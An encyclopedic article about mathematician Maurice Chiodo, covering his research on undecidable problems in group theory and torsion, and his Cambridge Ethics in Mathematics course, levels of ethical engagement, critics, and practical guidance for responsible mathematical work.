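# Maurice Chiodo: from group theory and computability to ethics in mathematics

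## Two doctorates and research on what can be computed about groups, to 2017

Maurice Chiodo is a mathematician and research associate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Outside algebra, he is best known for the Ethics in Mathematics Project, which studies the harm that mathematical work can do and teaches mathematicians to foresee it. He set up the project in 2016, according to CSER's profile *Maurice Chiodo*. By then he had been a pure mathematician for years. He has two PhDs in mathematics, from Cambridge and Melbourne, according to the University of Cambridge's *Maurice Chiodo*, and most of his early papers are about which questions about groups a computer can answer.

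### Groups and the word problem

A group is a collection of operations that can follow one another and can each be undone. The rotations that leave a regular hexagon looking the same form a group with six elements: turns of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. The turn of 0 degrees, which changes nothing, is the identity, written 1. Repeating the 60-degree turn produces all the others, so it *generates* the group. If we call this turn *a*, the single rule *a*⁶ = 1 determines the group. A finite presentation describes a group with finitely many generators and finitely many rules for which products of them are equal. Algebraists like presentations because a few lines can describe an infinite group.

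But a short description may be very hard to use. A *word* is a string of generators and their inverses, and the word problem is to decide whether two words stand for the same element. This is easy for the hexagon, where *a*⁸ equals *a*² because six turns cancel. For an arbitrary finite presentation, a computer can apply the rules in every possible order. This search eventually turns one word into the other if they are equal, but otherwise it runs forever, and nobody watching it can tell whether it is about to finish.

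In the 1950s Pyotr Novikov and William Boone showed that for some finitely presented groups there is no better method. Boone's construction turns a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a group in which a particular word equals the identity exactly when the machine halts on a given input. No algorithm (a fixed procedure that a computer can carry out on any input) can decide in general whether a machine will halt, which is called the halting problem, so none can solve the word problem in such a group. Problems that no single algorithm can solve for every input are called undecidable. *The hidden subgroup problem for infinite groups* (2025) contrasts the many groups that have fast algorithms for the word problem with those where it is as hard as the halting problem. Deciding whether a presentation describes the trivial group, which contains only the identity, is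 also as hard as the halting problem.

### Two theses and their common theme

It is hard to establish which thesis belongs to which university. The University of Melbourne staff page *Associate Professor Lawrence Reeves* lists Chiodo among Reeves's past postgraduates and gives the title "On the value of Information in group-theoretic decision problems", but no year. It also lists an earlier student project by Chiodo on braid theory. The second title, *Conditional decision problems in group theory* (2011), comes from a library record that names neither a university nor a supervisor.

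The 2011 thesis may well be the Melbourne one, although a process of elimination would make it the Cambridge one. The announcement for a seminar Chiodo gave in Cambridge, *Conditional decision problems in group theory* (Chiodo 2009), listed his affiliation as Melbourne, and the main paper on the same material acknowledges an Australian Postgraduate Award. Reeves's page may therefore carry a working title. The records do not confirm which university awarded the 2011 thesis, and they do not give a supervisor or a year for the Cambridge degree.

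*Dr Maurice Chiodo*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), describes both doctorates as work on how small amounts of additional information can make an incomputable problem solvable. For example, no algorithm can decide whether two finite presentations describe the same group. But if they are known to do so, a computer can find an explicit match between them by trying candidates until one works, as Chiodo (2011) explained in a Cambridge talk, *Decision problems concerning surjections and embeddings of groups*.

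One group embeds in another if the second contains a copy of the first with its structure intact. In *Finding non-trivial elements and splittings in groups* (2010), Chiodo proved that no general algorithm can construct an embedding between two groups, even when an embedding is guaranteed to exist. The search that works for matching groups fails here because an embedding must keep different elements different, and no finite amount of searching confirms that two words are unequal.

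### The generator that no algorithm can name

The clearest example in that paper concerns a group guaranteed to be non-trivial, meaning that it contains more than the identity. At least one of its generators must differ from the identity, because otherwise every product of generators would equal the identity and the group would contain nothing else. The question is whether a computer can identify such a generator.

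An algorithm can often find a non-trivial element of a non-trivial finitely presented group. One way is to add rules that make all the generators commute, so that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Algorithms can tell which generators are trivial in a finitely presented commutative group, and any generator that is non-trivial in the commutative version is also non-trivial in the original group. The hard cases are the *perfect* groups, whose commutative version is trivial. But if a non-trivial perfect group has two generators, both must be non-trivial. If one were trivial, the other would generate the whole group, which would then be commutative, and a commutative perfect group is trivial.

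For the same reason, the classical proof that triviality is undecidable does not settle Chiodo's question. The groups in that proof are perfect and need only two generators, so naming a non-trivial element in them is easy.

Chiodo got around this by combining such groups. He starts with a procedure that turns a program and an input into a finite presentation of a group that is trivial exactly when the program halts on that input. In the simplest case, he takes the two groups for a program *N* on inputs 0 and 1 and forms their *free product*, which has the generators and rules of both and no rules linking the two. The combined group is non-trivial as long as *N* fails to halt on at least one of these inputs.

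Suppose that some algorithm could always output a non-trivial generator. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own text, so *N* can run this algorithm on the combined presentation for *N* itself. If the algorithm outputs a generator from the half for input 0, *N* halts on input 0 and runs forever on input 1. If the generator comes from the other half, *N* does the reverse. *N* never halts on both inputs, so the combined group is non-trivial and the algorithm must output a generator. But that generator belongs to the half that *N* has just made trivial, so no such algorithm can exist.

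With more copies glued together, the same reasoning rules out any algorithm that outputs only words of at most *k* letters, for any fixed *k*. It does not rule out an algorithm that can output words of any length, because a long enough word can include letters from every piece.

In his 2011 thesis Chiodo removed the limit on length for a larger class of groups, those with *recursive* presentations, in which a computer program lists the rules, possibly forever. He proved that no algorithm can output a non-trivial element for every non-trivial group in that class. (Such a result is easier to prove for a larger class, since the algorithm must handle more cases.) He left the question open for finite presentations, but showed that it is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can turn every finite presentation into a word that is trivial if and only if the group is.

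Chiodo's question was of interest partly because of its link to a problem that James Wiegold posed in 1976. Wiegold asked whether every finitely generated perfect group can be made trivial by adding one well-chosen rule, *w* = 1. If the answer were yes, so would be the answer to Chiodo's question, because a computer could try all the extra rules in parallel until one made the group trivial, and the word in that rule would have to be non-trivial. Chiodo wrote that he expected the answer to both questions to be no.

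He also attacked Wiegold's problem directly. In *Finitely annihilated groups* (2010) he studied groups in which every element vanishes in some non-trivial finite image of the group. A finitely generated perfect group with this property would have settled the problem in the negative, because setting any one element equal to the identity would still leave a non-trivial group. He did not find one, but he showed that among finite groups, free groups and finitely generated solvable groups, the property holds exactly when the group's largest commutative image needs more than one generator, which rules out perfect examples in all three classes.

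Chiodo's guess about Wiegold's problem was right. In *The Wiegold problem and free products of left-orderable groups*, Chen and Lodha (2025) constructed finitely presented perfect groups that cannot be made trivial by adding a single rule. Their method is quite different from his. They take free products of groups whose elements can be ordered in a way that left multiplication preserves, and use surfaces and motions of the real line in their proof. The result rules out one route to an algorithm for finding non-trivial elements, but not every route, so it does not settle Chiodo's own question about finite presentations.

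### Torsion

The other main topic of his early work is *torsion*. A torsion element gives the identity when multiplied by itself some finite number of times, and the least such number is its order. In the hexagon group, the 60-degree turn has order 6, the 120-degree turn has order 3, the 180-degree turn has order 2 and the identity has order 1. These orders are exactly the factors of 6. In any group, the set of orders is closed under taking factors. For example, if *g* has order 6, then *g*² has order 3 and *g*³ has order 2. Similarly, any group with an element of order 4 also has one of order 2.

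In *On torsion in finitely presented groups* (2011), Chiodo showed that the sets of finite orders of elements in finitely presented groups are exactly the Σ₂⁰ sets closed under taking factors. Here the order 1, which every group has, is left out of the sets and does not count as a factor.

Σ₂⁰ is a level in a hierarchy that ranks sets by how far they are from being computable. A set of numbers is Σ₂⁰ if there is a relation *R*, which a computer can check in any particular case, such that *n* is in the set exactly when some *x* makes *R*(*n*, *x*, *y*) true for all *y*. The set of torsion orders fits this definition because *n* is an order exactly when there is a word *w*, with a derivation of *w*ⁿ = 1, such that no derivation shows that a lower positive power of *w* is 1.

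Surprisingly, the theorem also shows that nothing else restricts the set. The primes, for instance, are closed under taking factors other than 1, so the orders of the non-identity torsion elements in some finitely presented group are exactly the primes. Such a group may also have elements of infinite order, which the theorem does not restrict. The set can even be one that no computer program can list.

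A construction Chiodo uses for a single prime *p* shows roughly how this is possible. He starts with infinitely many generators *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, each of order *p*. He then runs a program on all inputs in parallel, and whenever it halts on input *j*, he adds rules that make *x*₀ up to *x*ⱼ trivial. If the program halts on only finitely many inputs, some generators remain nontrivial and the group has elements of order *p*, but if it halts on infinitely many, every generator becomes trivial. Whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs is among the hardest Σ₂⁰ questions, so whether the group has torsion can encode any Σ₂⁰ question.

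These groups have infinitely many generators and rules. To get back to finite presentations, Chiodo used Graham Higman's embedding theorem, which shows that any recursively presented group can be embedded in a finitely presented one. He also needed the fact that this can be done without introducing new torsion orders, which he extracted from a textbook proof.

The same observation yields a universal finitely presented torsion-free group, which contains a copy of every finitely presented torsion-free group. A group is torsion-free if its only element of finite order is the identity. Oleg Belegradek had already published this result with a different proof, and Chiodo's paper credits him.

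No program can list all torsion-free presentations and no others, so Chiodo could not simply combine them in a free product and apply Higman's theorem. Instead, he listed all presentations and made each group torsion-free by making its torsion elements trivial, repeating the step as often as necessary. This leaves groups without torsion unchanged, so the combined group still contains all of them.

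### From Milan and Neuchâtel to the Cambridge fellowship

The addresses and funding notes on Chiodo's papers show roughly where he worked over the next few years. *The subgroup identification problem for finitely presented groups* (2011) lists an address at the Università degli Studi di Milano. By 2013 he was in Neuchâtel, the address on *A note on torsion length* (Chiodo and Vyas, 2013), and the Swiss National Science Foundation was among his funders. An Italian research grant at Milan also supported that paper. The papers do not show in which months either post began or ended.

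On 1 October 2015 Chiodo began a two-year EU fellowship at Cambridge. *Algorithms in algebra and topology*, the project's report in the EU research database CORDIS, presents embedding theorems as the project's main tool. When one group can be computably embedded in another, undecidable problems can be carried over from the first to the second. The report is based on Chiodo's own account, but the papers confirm its main mathematical results.

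Chiodo returned to the repeated removal of torsion in work with Rishi Vyas. Making all torsion elements trivial can create new ones. For example, *z* has infinite order in the group with generators *x*, *y* and *z* and the rules *x*³ = 1, *y*³ = 1 and *xy* = *z*³. Once *x* and *y* are made trivial, the last rule becomes *z*³ = 1, so *z* is a torsion element. The *torsion length* of a group is the number of rounds needed before no torsion remains, which is two here.

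In their 2013 paper, Chiodo and Vyas built finitely presented groups of every finite torsion length, and a recursively presented group for which no finite number of rounds is enough. They did not know whether a finitely presented group could also have this last property. Chiodo and Vyas (2016), in *Torsion, torsion length and finitely presented groups*, showed that one can. They checked each step of Stål Aanderaa and Daniel Cohen's version of Higman's embedding and found that it preserves torsion length. Applying it to their recursively presented group gave a finitely presented group with the same property.

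They then improved the example. Starting from a presentation with rules *r*₁ = 1, *r*₂ = 1 and so on, they added a new generator *t* and replaced the old rules with *t*ᵏ = 1 and (*r*ᵢ*t*)ᵏ = 1, where *k* is at least 12. Removing the torsion makes *t* and each *r*ᵢ*t* trivial, so each *r*ᵢ is trivial too, which gives back the original group. The new group has a much more orderly geometry than the old one may have had. It also contains a torsion-free subgroup of finite index, meaning that finitely many shifted copies of that subgroup cover the whole group. So a group can be close to torsion-free in this sense and still produce new torsion every time the existing torsion is removed.

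Chiodo and Zachiri McKenzie generalised the universal torsion-free group. For a set *X* of numbers, they required only that *g* be the identity whenever *g*ⁿ = 1 for some *n* in *X*. If *X* = {2}, for example, the group can have elements of order 3 but not of order 2. They proved that a universal finitely presented group of this kind exists for every *X* that a computer program can list.

In *Preserving torsion orders when embedding into groups with 'small' finite presentations*, Chiodo and Michael Hill (2016) reduced the presentation of such a group to 8 generators and 26 rules. The numbers come from an older construction by Boone and Donald Collins, which Chiodo and Hill had to reassemble from several papers to check that it, too, preserves torsion orders. "Small" refers to the number of generators and rules, but a single rule can be very long. They wrote out most of an intermediate presentation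 with 13 generators and 33 rules, omitting one rule because of its extreme length, and did not write out the final version.

Some of the fellowship's plans were unfinished when the report appeared. Chiodo and McKenzie were preparing a survey of Slobodskoi's proof that no algorithm can determine which statements hold in all finite groups. According to CORDIS, Slobodskoi's original paper contained errors and omissions. Chiodo was also in talks with Cambridge University Press about a graduate textbook on decision problems in group theory. A second book under discussion, on ethics for working mathematicians, grew out of a seminar course he had started for Cambridge undergraduates during the fellowship.

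## A careers-day talk becomes a course and a project, 2015 to 2019

The seminar course began with a few remarks about a careers fair. This account comes from the published course notes, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), and rests largely on Chiodo's own memory.

As an undergraduate, Chiodo learned the equation for how neutrons spread through nuclear material and used it to calculate the minimum radius of a bomb. He found it strange that the teaching included no discussion of what such knowledge could lead to. Later he watched the 2008 financial crisis, the 2013 revelations about state surveillance and the rise of the big technology companies, and he saw the work of mathematicians behind all of them.

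In October 2015 Chiodo had just arrived in Cambridge and was teaching a third-year course on the theory of computation. One of his lectures fell on the day of the faculty's careers event. Afterwards he told the students they were free to go, but nobody left, and he spoke for nine minutes. He said that mathematicians make powerful tools and should think about who they give them to. He also warned that employers may pressure people to act against their own judgement, and explained how to answer the argument "If you don't do it, someone else will".

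Chiodo and Clifton later spelled out the answer in *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics* (2019). Few people have the necessary training, so a refusal can make a difference, and an employer can honestly say only that someone else *might* do the work.

The students applauded. Some emailed to thank him for the first serious discussion of ethics they had heard from a member of the faculty, although he had not used the word. A week later, colleagues asked him about his "25 minute talk". Chiodo thinks it seemed longer to the students because the content was so new, though its length may also have grown in the retelling. He suggested a seminar series to his colleagues, but almost none were interested. He gave the first lecture on "Ethics in Mathematics" anyway, on 22 April 2016. A 2018 article he wrote with Dennis Müller, now online as *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement* (2022), also dates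 the start of the seminars to that month and mentions guest speakers from industry, universities and intelligence agencies.

### Course, society and project

Piers Bursill-Hall, a colleague who had taught the history of mathematics in the faculty for decades, did take an interest. Between 2016 and 2019 he helped work out many of the ideas in the course, and Chiodo writes that it would never have existed without him. Chiodo designed and gave the lectures himself.

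After the first lectures in 2016, students founded the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society, which is independent of the university and has been the course's main host. Müller, then an undergraduate, began contributing ideas in 2017 and later became the society's president. In the summer of 2018 he, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall took on nine students, who looked up more case studies for the lectures. That summer the course took its present form and the Ethics in Mathematics Project began. The project produces research papers and teaching material.

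This probably explains why sources disagree about when the project began. CSER's profile gives 2016, which is right for the lectures and the society, but 2018 is the better date for the project. Chiodo also wrote, in an article for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), that the lectures came first and led to the project. Some sources call him the project's founder and others its co-founder. Both descriptions are reasonable, since he started the lectures on his own initiative but was working with Bursill-Hall and Müller by the time the project took shape.

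The work was already reaching people outside Cambridge. In April 2018 Chiodo, Bursill-Hall and their students held the first Ethics in Mathematics conference, which drew legal scholars and computer scientists as well as mathematicians, according to Buell and Piercey (2019), in *Ethics in Mathematics*. That December he ran a session called *Mathematicians acting amorally* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. In December 2019 the European Mathematical Society's newsletter reprinted two articles from the London Mathematical Society's newsletter. One, by Chiodo and Toby Clifton, argued that mathematicians need to think about ethics. The other, *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics* by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall (2019), explained how to teach it.

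Chiodo's EU fellowship was for algebra, but the CORDIS report names the ethics syllabus as the fellowship's key output for society. The report also states, without giving evidence, that no European university had taught ethics to undergraduate mathematicians before.

The course is voluntary, has no examination and does not count towards a degree. Cambridge's mathematics faculty has a tradition of optional courses like this. Because a student society hosts it, the faculty has no say over the content. The arrangement also spared Chiodo an argument over which mathematics to drop from the timetable. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall report that some colleagues thought there was no ethics in mathematics to teach, while others thought it too obvious to need teaching. The two men took a third objection more seriously, that a mathematics department is the wrong place to teach ethics, and called it "entirely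 reasonable".

### Two exercises

The course has eight lectures. The first is meant to show that mathematicians can learn ethics in mathematics. Students first say what the phrase means to them, typically "Nothing" or "Mathematics can't hurt anyone". They then work on two problems and answer again.

The first problem, which Chiodo took from the mathematician Bonnie Shulman, is to find the best route for a pipe from an offshore oil platform to a refinery on a straight coast. Chiodo, Müller and Shah (2023), in *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics*, give the full calculation. Let the platform be a distance *D*₁ from the coast and the refinery a distance *D*₂ along it from the nearest point. Pipe costs *c*₁ per kilometre at sea and *c*₂ on land. If *x* is the length of pipe on land, the total cost is

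*C*(*x*) = *c*₂*x* + *c*₁√(*D*₁² + (*D*₂ − *x*)²).

If pipe costs more at sea and the refinery is far enough along the coast, setting the derivative to zero gives cos *θ* = *c*₂/*c*₁, where *θ* is the angle between the underwater pipe and the shore. Suppose the platform is 10 km out, the refinery is 20 km along the coast and pipe costs twice as much at sea. The angle is 60 degrees, and the pipe should come ashore about 5.8 km along the coast. If a kilometre on land costs 1 unit, this route costs about 37.3 units. Taking the shortest way to the shore would cost 40, and laying the whole pipe under water would cost about 44.7.

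In the lecture, Chiodo leaves out the distances and prices and asks the students what else they need to know. They usually ask for those numbers and seldom ask about anything else, such as whether the pipe would cross a coral reef or run through a school, how hard an underwater leak would be to repair, or whether the company should build a wind farm instead. It is a little unfair to read much into this, because anyone who hears the question in a mathematics lecture will expect a calculus problem, but Chiodo's complaint is partly about that expectation.

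The second problem concerns a disease in a population with *U* uninfected and *I* infected members:

d*U*/d*t* = *U*(1 − (*U* + *I*)) − *βUI*

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − (*U* + *I*)) + *βUI* − *δI*

Without the disease, the population grows to a ceiling, which the equations set at 1. The infection rate is *β*, and infected people die of the disease at rate *δ*. Nobody recovers, and the children of infected people are infected too. If *β* is 3/4, the population settles at the levels below. The last column is *δ* times *I*, the number of deaths from the disease per unit of time.

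| Mortality rate *δ* | Uninfected | Infected | Total | Deaths per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.16 |
| 2/5 | 0 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.24 |
| 3/5 | 8/15 | 4/15 | 4/5 | 0.16 |

Now suppose a new drug cuts the mortality rate from 3/5 to 2/5. Patients live longer and infect more people, so everyone ends up infected and the total population falls from 4/5 to 3/5. These totals are shares of the level the population would reach without the disease, and they reflect births as well as deaths, although Chiodo describes them as shares of the original population that survive. A mortality rate of 3/5 also does not mean that three in five patients die.

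The students discuss whether to distribute the drug, first as the friend or parent of a patient and then as head of the health service or prime minister. Chiodo tells them that this is a version of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. He also asks whether they have only two options. There may be a third, which is to combine the drug with another measure. Under the same equations, if the drug lowers *δ* to 2/5 and the other measure lowers *β* below 2/5, the disease dies out and the population returns to 1.

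The students then say again what ethics in mathematics means to them, giving answers such as "What is the right question to be answering?" Chiodo finds this improvement after about 20 minutes remarkable. It is fairly weak evidence, since the students are volunteers who have just worked through pointed questions, and their answers can't show whether the effect lasts.

### From some mathematics to all of it

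The structure of the rest of the course comes from logic. Lectures 2 to 4 argue that *there exist* ethical issues in mathematics, using cases from finance, surveillance and algorithms that make decisions about people. Lectures 5 to 7 argue that such issues arise *for all* mathematics, drawing on law, the habits of mathematicians and workplace psychology. The last lecture is about what to do. Chiodo puts the cases first because he expects some students to struggle with the more theoretical argument, and because they need time to cope with the idea that their favourite subject can do harm.

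The second step is much harder than the first. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall acknowledge that no number of examples can prove a statement about all mathematics. They argue instead that outside controls on mathematical work are weak and that mathematicians learn to remove everything non-mathematical from a problem. They add that someone always pays for the work and has reasons for doing so.

Chiodo and Clifton test the claim on number theory, one of the purest fields. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as factoring large numbers is slow. They asked many mathematicians what they would do if they found a fast method, and a typical answer was to put it online immediately. When told that this could wreck internet commerce, one replied that it was other people's fault for using RSA.

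This shows that a serious ethical issue can arise in very abstract work, but not that every theorem raises one. The claim is easier to defend as advice that every mathematician should ask who is paying for the work and how they will use it. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall end their argument with these questions.

### The levels of ethical engagement

In 2018 Chiodo and Bursill-Hall published a discussion paper, "Four Levels of Ethical Engagement", which sorts mathematicians by what they do about ethical issues. The paper also includes a level 0, so there are five levels in all. Chiodo gives most of the following examples.

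- Level 0 is the belief that there is no ethics in mathematics, or that the consequences are somebody else's responsibility. The mathematician who blamed the users of RSA is a good example.
- At level 1, mathematicians realise that their work raises ethical issues and change what they do themselves. They might check that a dataset was obtained legally, or, at the extreme, become whistle-blowers like Edward Snowden.
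- Level 2 means speaking out to other mathematicians, for instance by starting a course or a student society.
- Level 3 is "taking a seat at the tables of power". Cédric Villani, a winner of the Fields Medal, ran for public office in France.
- Level 4 is calling out the bad mathematics of others. The Royal Statistical Society did this when it criticised the statistical evidence in the case of Sally Clark, a British woman wrongly imprisoned for murdering her two children. In that case the mathematics was wrong. It can also be sound and still do harm, as when Cambridge Analytica used personal data to target political advertising. The mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye helped journalists to expose the company.

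The levels measure how far an activity takes mathematicians away from their own mathematics, not how good they are. Snowden, who risked prison, is therefore at level 1, below someone who writes a blog post about ethics, at level 2. Chiodo and Müller called the scheme "artificial and simplistic" in their 2018 article, but Rycroft-Smith, Müller and colleagues, including Chiodo, later adapted it for schools in *A useful ethics framework for mathematics teachers* (2022).

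### The objections of Roman Kossak

Roman Kossak, a logician who worked at the City University of New York, gives the most detailed criticism of the levels in *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025). He became curious about the Cambridge project because of remarks by Alexandre Borovik, a retired Manchester mathematician, in an article on mathematics as a tool and a weapon.

Kossak objects to the 2018 paper and does not repeat these remarks. Borovik himself doesn't regard mathematics as harmless. In *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, Borovik (2026) calls a later version of his article a manifesto on the main moral issues of the subject. Devlin, in a column about that version, also titled *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, quotes him as writing that mathematics was "born as a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control". Chiodo takes a milder view, calling mathematics a universal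 tool that can help or harm.

Kossak finds the paper's picture of a typical mathematician "cartoonish and false". Chiodo and Bursill-Hall had described people who avoid publicity and committees, can be ruthless in arguments by email and have no training for political debate. Kossak remembers very different people from his studies in Warsaw in the 1970s, when the mathematics department was a centre of opposition to the government. Janusz Onyszkiewicz, who taught him model theory, became a spokesman for the Solidarity movement, was interned for a year and later served twice as minister of defence.

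The paper admits that it is generalising. Most of Kossak's examples miss its main point, because a mathematician can risk prison for democracy without ever asking what his theorems are for. George Wilmers is an exception. He helped to organise a logic conference in Denmark in 1971 in protest against one in Cambridge that had NATO funding, so he was asking who pays for mathematics, as Chiodo wants mathematicians to do.

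Kossak's objection about the evidence is stronger. The paper's description of mathematicians seems to rest on its authors' experience, as his does on his own. In *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022), Müller wrote that the apparently common belief that there is no ethics in mathematics urgently needs more research. Chiodo and Clifton also describe mathematicians more kindly than the 2018 paper does. They write that most mathematicians they have met would baulk at acting unethically, and that many don't realise mathematical work can do harm.

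Kossak places himself at level 0 because he does not believe that mathematics raises any issues that general ethics would not cover, though he cares about professional ethics and is happy to discuss it. His view is not quite the same as thinking that there is no ethics in mathematics, or that the consequences are someone else's problem, so none of the levels really describes it.

One answer to Kossak is that general principles are of little use until somebody notices a problem. Everyone agrees that courts should not convict people on false evidence, but it may take a statistician to see that a calculation is wrong. This is a good reason to train mathematicians to look for such problems, though it doesn't make the principles specific to mathematics. Chiodo more or less accepts this when he describes his subject as a branch of applied ethics.

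Kossak also objects that ethics is one of the hardest parts of philosophy, and that nobody can discuss it seriously without acknowledging this. The course deliberately leaves out ethical theory, and Chiodo and Bursill-Hall advise against having a philosopher teach the course because they find that mathematics students are not receptive to philosophical language. But they do acknowledge the difficulty, writing that there is no universally agreed ethical framework. When people ask "Whose ethics?", they answer "Yours!" This avoids preaching, but it gives students little help with a conflict of values like the one in the disease exercise.

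Kossak thinks that a course cannot make people behave ethically, and that they learn good conduct from role models. He gives the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party, as an example of how little learning does to prevent bad conduct. The Cambridge course has the more modest aim of helping students notice ethical questions. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall agree that colleagues matter, and warn that a lecturer's dismissive remark can damage the teaching. But there seems to be no study of whether people who took the course behave differently afterwards. There are only personal accounts, such as *Our Experience and Learnings from the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Course*, in which Yasmine and Siewert wrote that the hardest thing to teach a mathematician is to do less mathematics.

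Finally, Kossak thinks the paper neglects general education. By his count, it uses the word "education" only once. He argues that non-mathematicians often know too little mathematics to follow even a good explanation, so better mathematics teaching for everyone should come before special training for mathematicians. But the two are compatible, and experts would still need to check technical work even if schools were better.

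Kossak is also sceptical about training mathematicians for policy debates, as level 3 recommends. He asks whom people should trust if each side brings its own mathematician, a good question that the descriptions of level 3 do not answer. He then quotes the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's advice never to wash one's dirty linen in public. But Rota was warning mathematicians not to run down their colleagues in front of other departments. If treated as a general rule, his advice would exclude most of level 4, including the criticism of the evidence against Sally Clark.

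Neither Chiodo nor Bursill-Hall appears to have published a reply to Kossak. In his 2026 course notes, Chiodo still places most mathematicians at level 0.

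## King's College and practical guidance written with Dennis Müller, from 2019

In 2019 Chiodo left the mathematics faculty for King's College, Cambridge, where he was a Fellow and College Teaching Officer in mathematics until 2023. A college teaching officer works for a college rather than a university department and teaches that college's undergraduates. He continued to give the ethics course every autumn, according to his course notes, and moved it online during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021.

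He also sat on the ethics advisory group of Machine Intelligence Garage UK, a programme that supports AI start-ups. According to one University of Cambridge profile, he did this for three years and worked with over 25 start-ups. His CSER profile, also from Cambridge, gives over two years and over 30 start-ups. These figures differ but do not strictly contradict each other. Neither profile gives dates or names the companies.

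Chiodo wrote most of his practical guidance with Dennis Müller, his most frequent co-author on ethics. Müller, the former president of the student society, was a mature undergraduate at Cambridge from 2017 to 2020 and then moved to RWTH Aachen University in Germany. When the two published their field guide in 2024, he was still a graduate student there and was also a research affiliate at CSER. The lectures had mostly been about what can go wrong, while the joint work is more about what a mathematician should do to prevent it.

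### Why medicine's oath does not fit

A popular suggestion is for mathematicians to swear an oath, as many doctors do. *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2022) traces the idea back to 1952, when William Freeman proposed principles for statisticians. Jean-Pierre Brans later wrote an oath for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, but only 75 researchers had signed it by 2009. After the 2008 financial crisis, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott wrote one for financial modellers, in which they promise to remember that the world "doesn't satisfy my equations". In 2019, the mathematician Hannah Fry called for an oath for the whole subject. Chiodo notes that such calls usually follow large-scale harm in which mathematics played a part.

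Müller and his co-authors went through a 1964 version of the medical oath, which a third of American medical schools use, to see whether the oath could be adapted. Some of it carries over easily, such as the promise to admit when one doesn't know something and to call in colleagues. This would have been good advice for those who modelled the spread of Covid-19 in care homes. They didn't consult representatives of the homes, overestimated how well the homes were shielded from the outside world and failed to predict the outbreaks.

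But the oath begins as a covenant with the profession, and mathematics as a whole has no body that licenses its members. It is also hard to say who a mathematician's patient is. A search engine affects its users, its advertisers and the company's funders, and their interests can conflict. A doctor can usually see the patient and ask how the treatment is going, whereas a mathematician may never meet the people affected or hear that something went wrong. Doctors also mostly treat people who are ill, while mathematicians often try to improve systems that already work, so it is less clear when a mathematician needs to intervene.

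Professional ethics is still possible in mathematics despite these differences. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, have had a regulated profession since the nineteenth century, when some new British insurers collected premiums for years and then went bankrupt. The law also partly answers the point about distance. In the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. She had no contract with the manufacturer, because a café had sold the drink, but the court held that manufacturers must take care to avoid harm they can reasonably foresee. Müller and colleagues apply the same principle to mathematical products, and add that failing to look for the harm is no excuse.

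They recommend starting locally, with universities and employers writing ethical commitments into their own mission statements. This is quicker than getting all mathematicians to agree on a code, and the statements would reflect the ethics of the people in the institution. Their proposal to include underrepresented groups in the drafting reduces the risk that an institution writes a statement to suit its own interests, but doesn't remove it. Professional societies would then call for ethics courses in all accredited degrees, work towards an international code and publish the results of investigations into complaints.

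Chiodo's view of the oath has become a little firmer. According to the 2022 paper, an oath alone might not be sufficient. Chiodo and Müller (2024), in *A Field Guide to Ethics in Mathematics*, write that one "may be necessary", and the heading in Chiodo's 2026 course notes is "Necessary, but not sufficient". The arguments support "not sufficient" much better than "necessary". In the same chapter Chiodo writes that an oath might be unsuitable for now and would come naturally as a last step, once mathematicians have the training and incentives to act on it. He also suggests that doctors swear an oath because they are ethical, not the other way round. If so, an oath would be a sign that the reforms had worked, and it is hard to see why the reforms would need one.

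### A checklist for a whole project

*Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (Chiodo and Müller, 2023) follows a project from the first idea to the aftermath of an emergency, in ten stages that they call pillars. It is more practical than the many ethics frameworks that list desirable outcomes without explaining how to reach them. Chiodo compares listing outcomes in this way to giving a mathematician a differential equation and saying that any function that satisfies it will do. CSER lists the Manifesto as a tool for work on AI and machine learning as well as other modelling.

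Each pillar divides into two to four tasks, each task into three to five questions, and each question into three to five checkpoints. That makes at least 180 checkpoints, although each pillar takes only about two pages.

In early 2024, students on Chiodo's advanced course applied the pillars to an imaginary AI system for planning bus routes and timetables in Canterbury, a small English city. Yasmine and Siewert, who took part and later wrote papers with Chiodo, describe what the group discussed at each stage.

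In Pillar 1, *deciding whether to begin*, the team asks who is paying for the work, what they want from it and who will own the result. It considers who would gain or lose, and what would happen if nobody did the work. It checks for standard, obscure and totally unexpected problems, and for deliberate misuse as well as accidental harm. It also has to consider non-mathematical solutions and explain why the problem needs mathematics. Someone must be accountable for each part of the project, including the ethics, and the plan must set aside resources for ethical questions. Chiodo and Müller warn that "the project" can become more important to a team than what it produces.

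The students were tempted to start designing straight away, but the pillar made them ask whether a new system would address anything that mattered to residents, and whether some groups would suffer more than others. If Canterbury's buses were late because there were too few drivers, for example, a better algorithm would help little. Chiodo's summary gives no rule for how bad the answers must be before a team should abandon the project. The people asking these questions may also lack the power to stop the work, which is a good reason for the Manifesto to address managers too.

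Pillar 2, *diversity and perspectives*, is about what the team doesn't know. It covers hiring and working conditions, and includes advice for managers to reward people who find problems. None of the students had planned a city, driven a bus or used one as a visually impaired person, so they discussed how to reach people who had.

Under Pillar 3, *handling data and information*, the team asks whether it has a legal and moral right to its data, whether it needs all the data, and whether people can find and remove their own records. Pillar 4, *data manipulation and inference*, is about quality and bias. The team checks that the data match the setting where the product will be used, and writes down any defects. Passenger records, for instance, leave out people who stopped taking the bus because the service was poor. The students also asked whether someone could use their data to exclude people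 from the buses.

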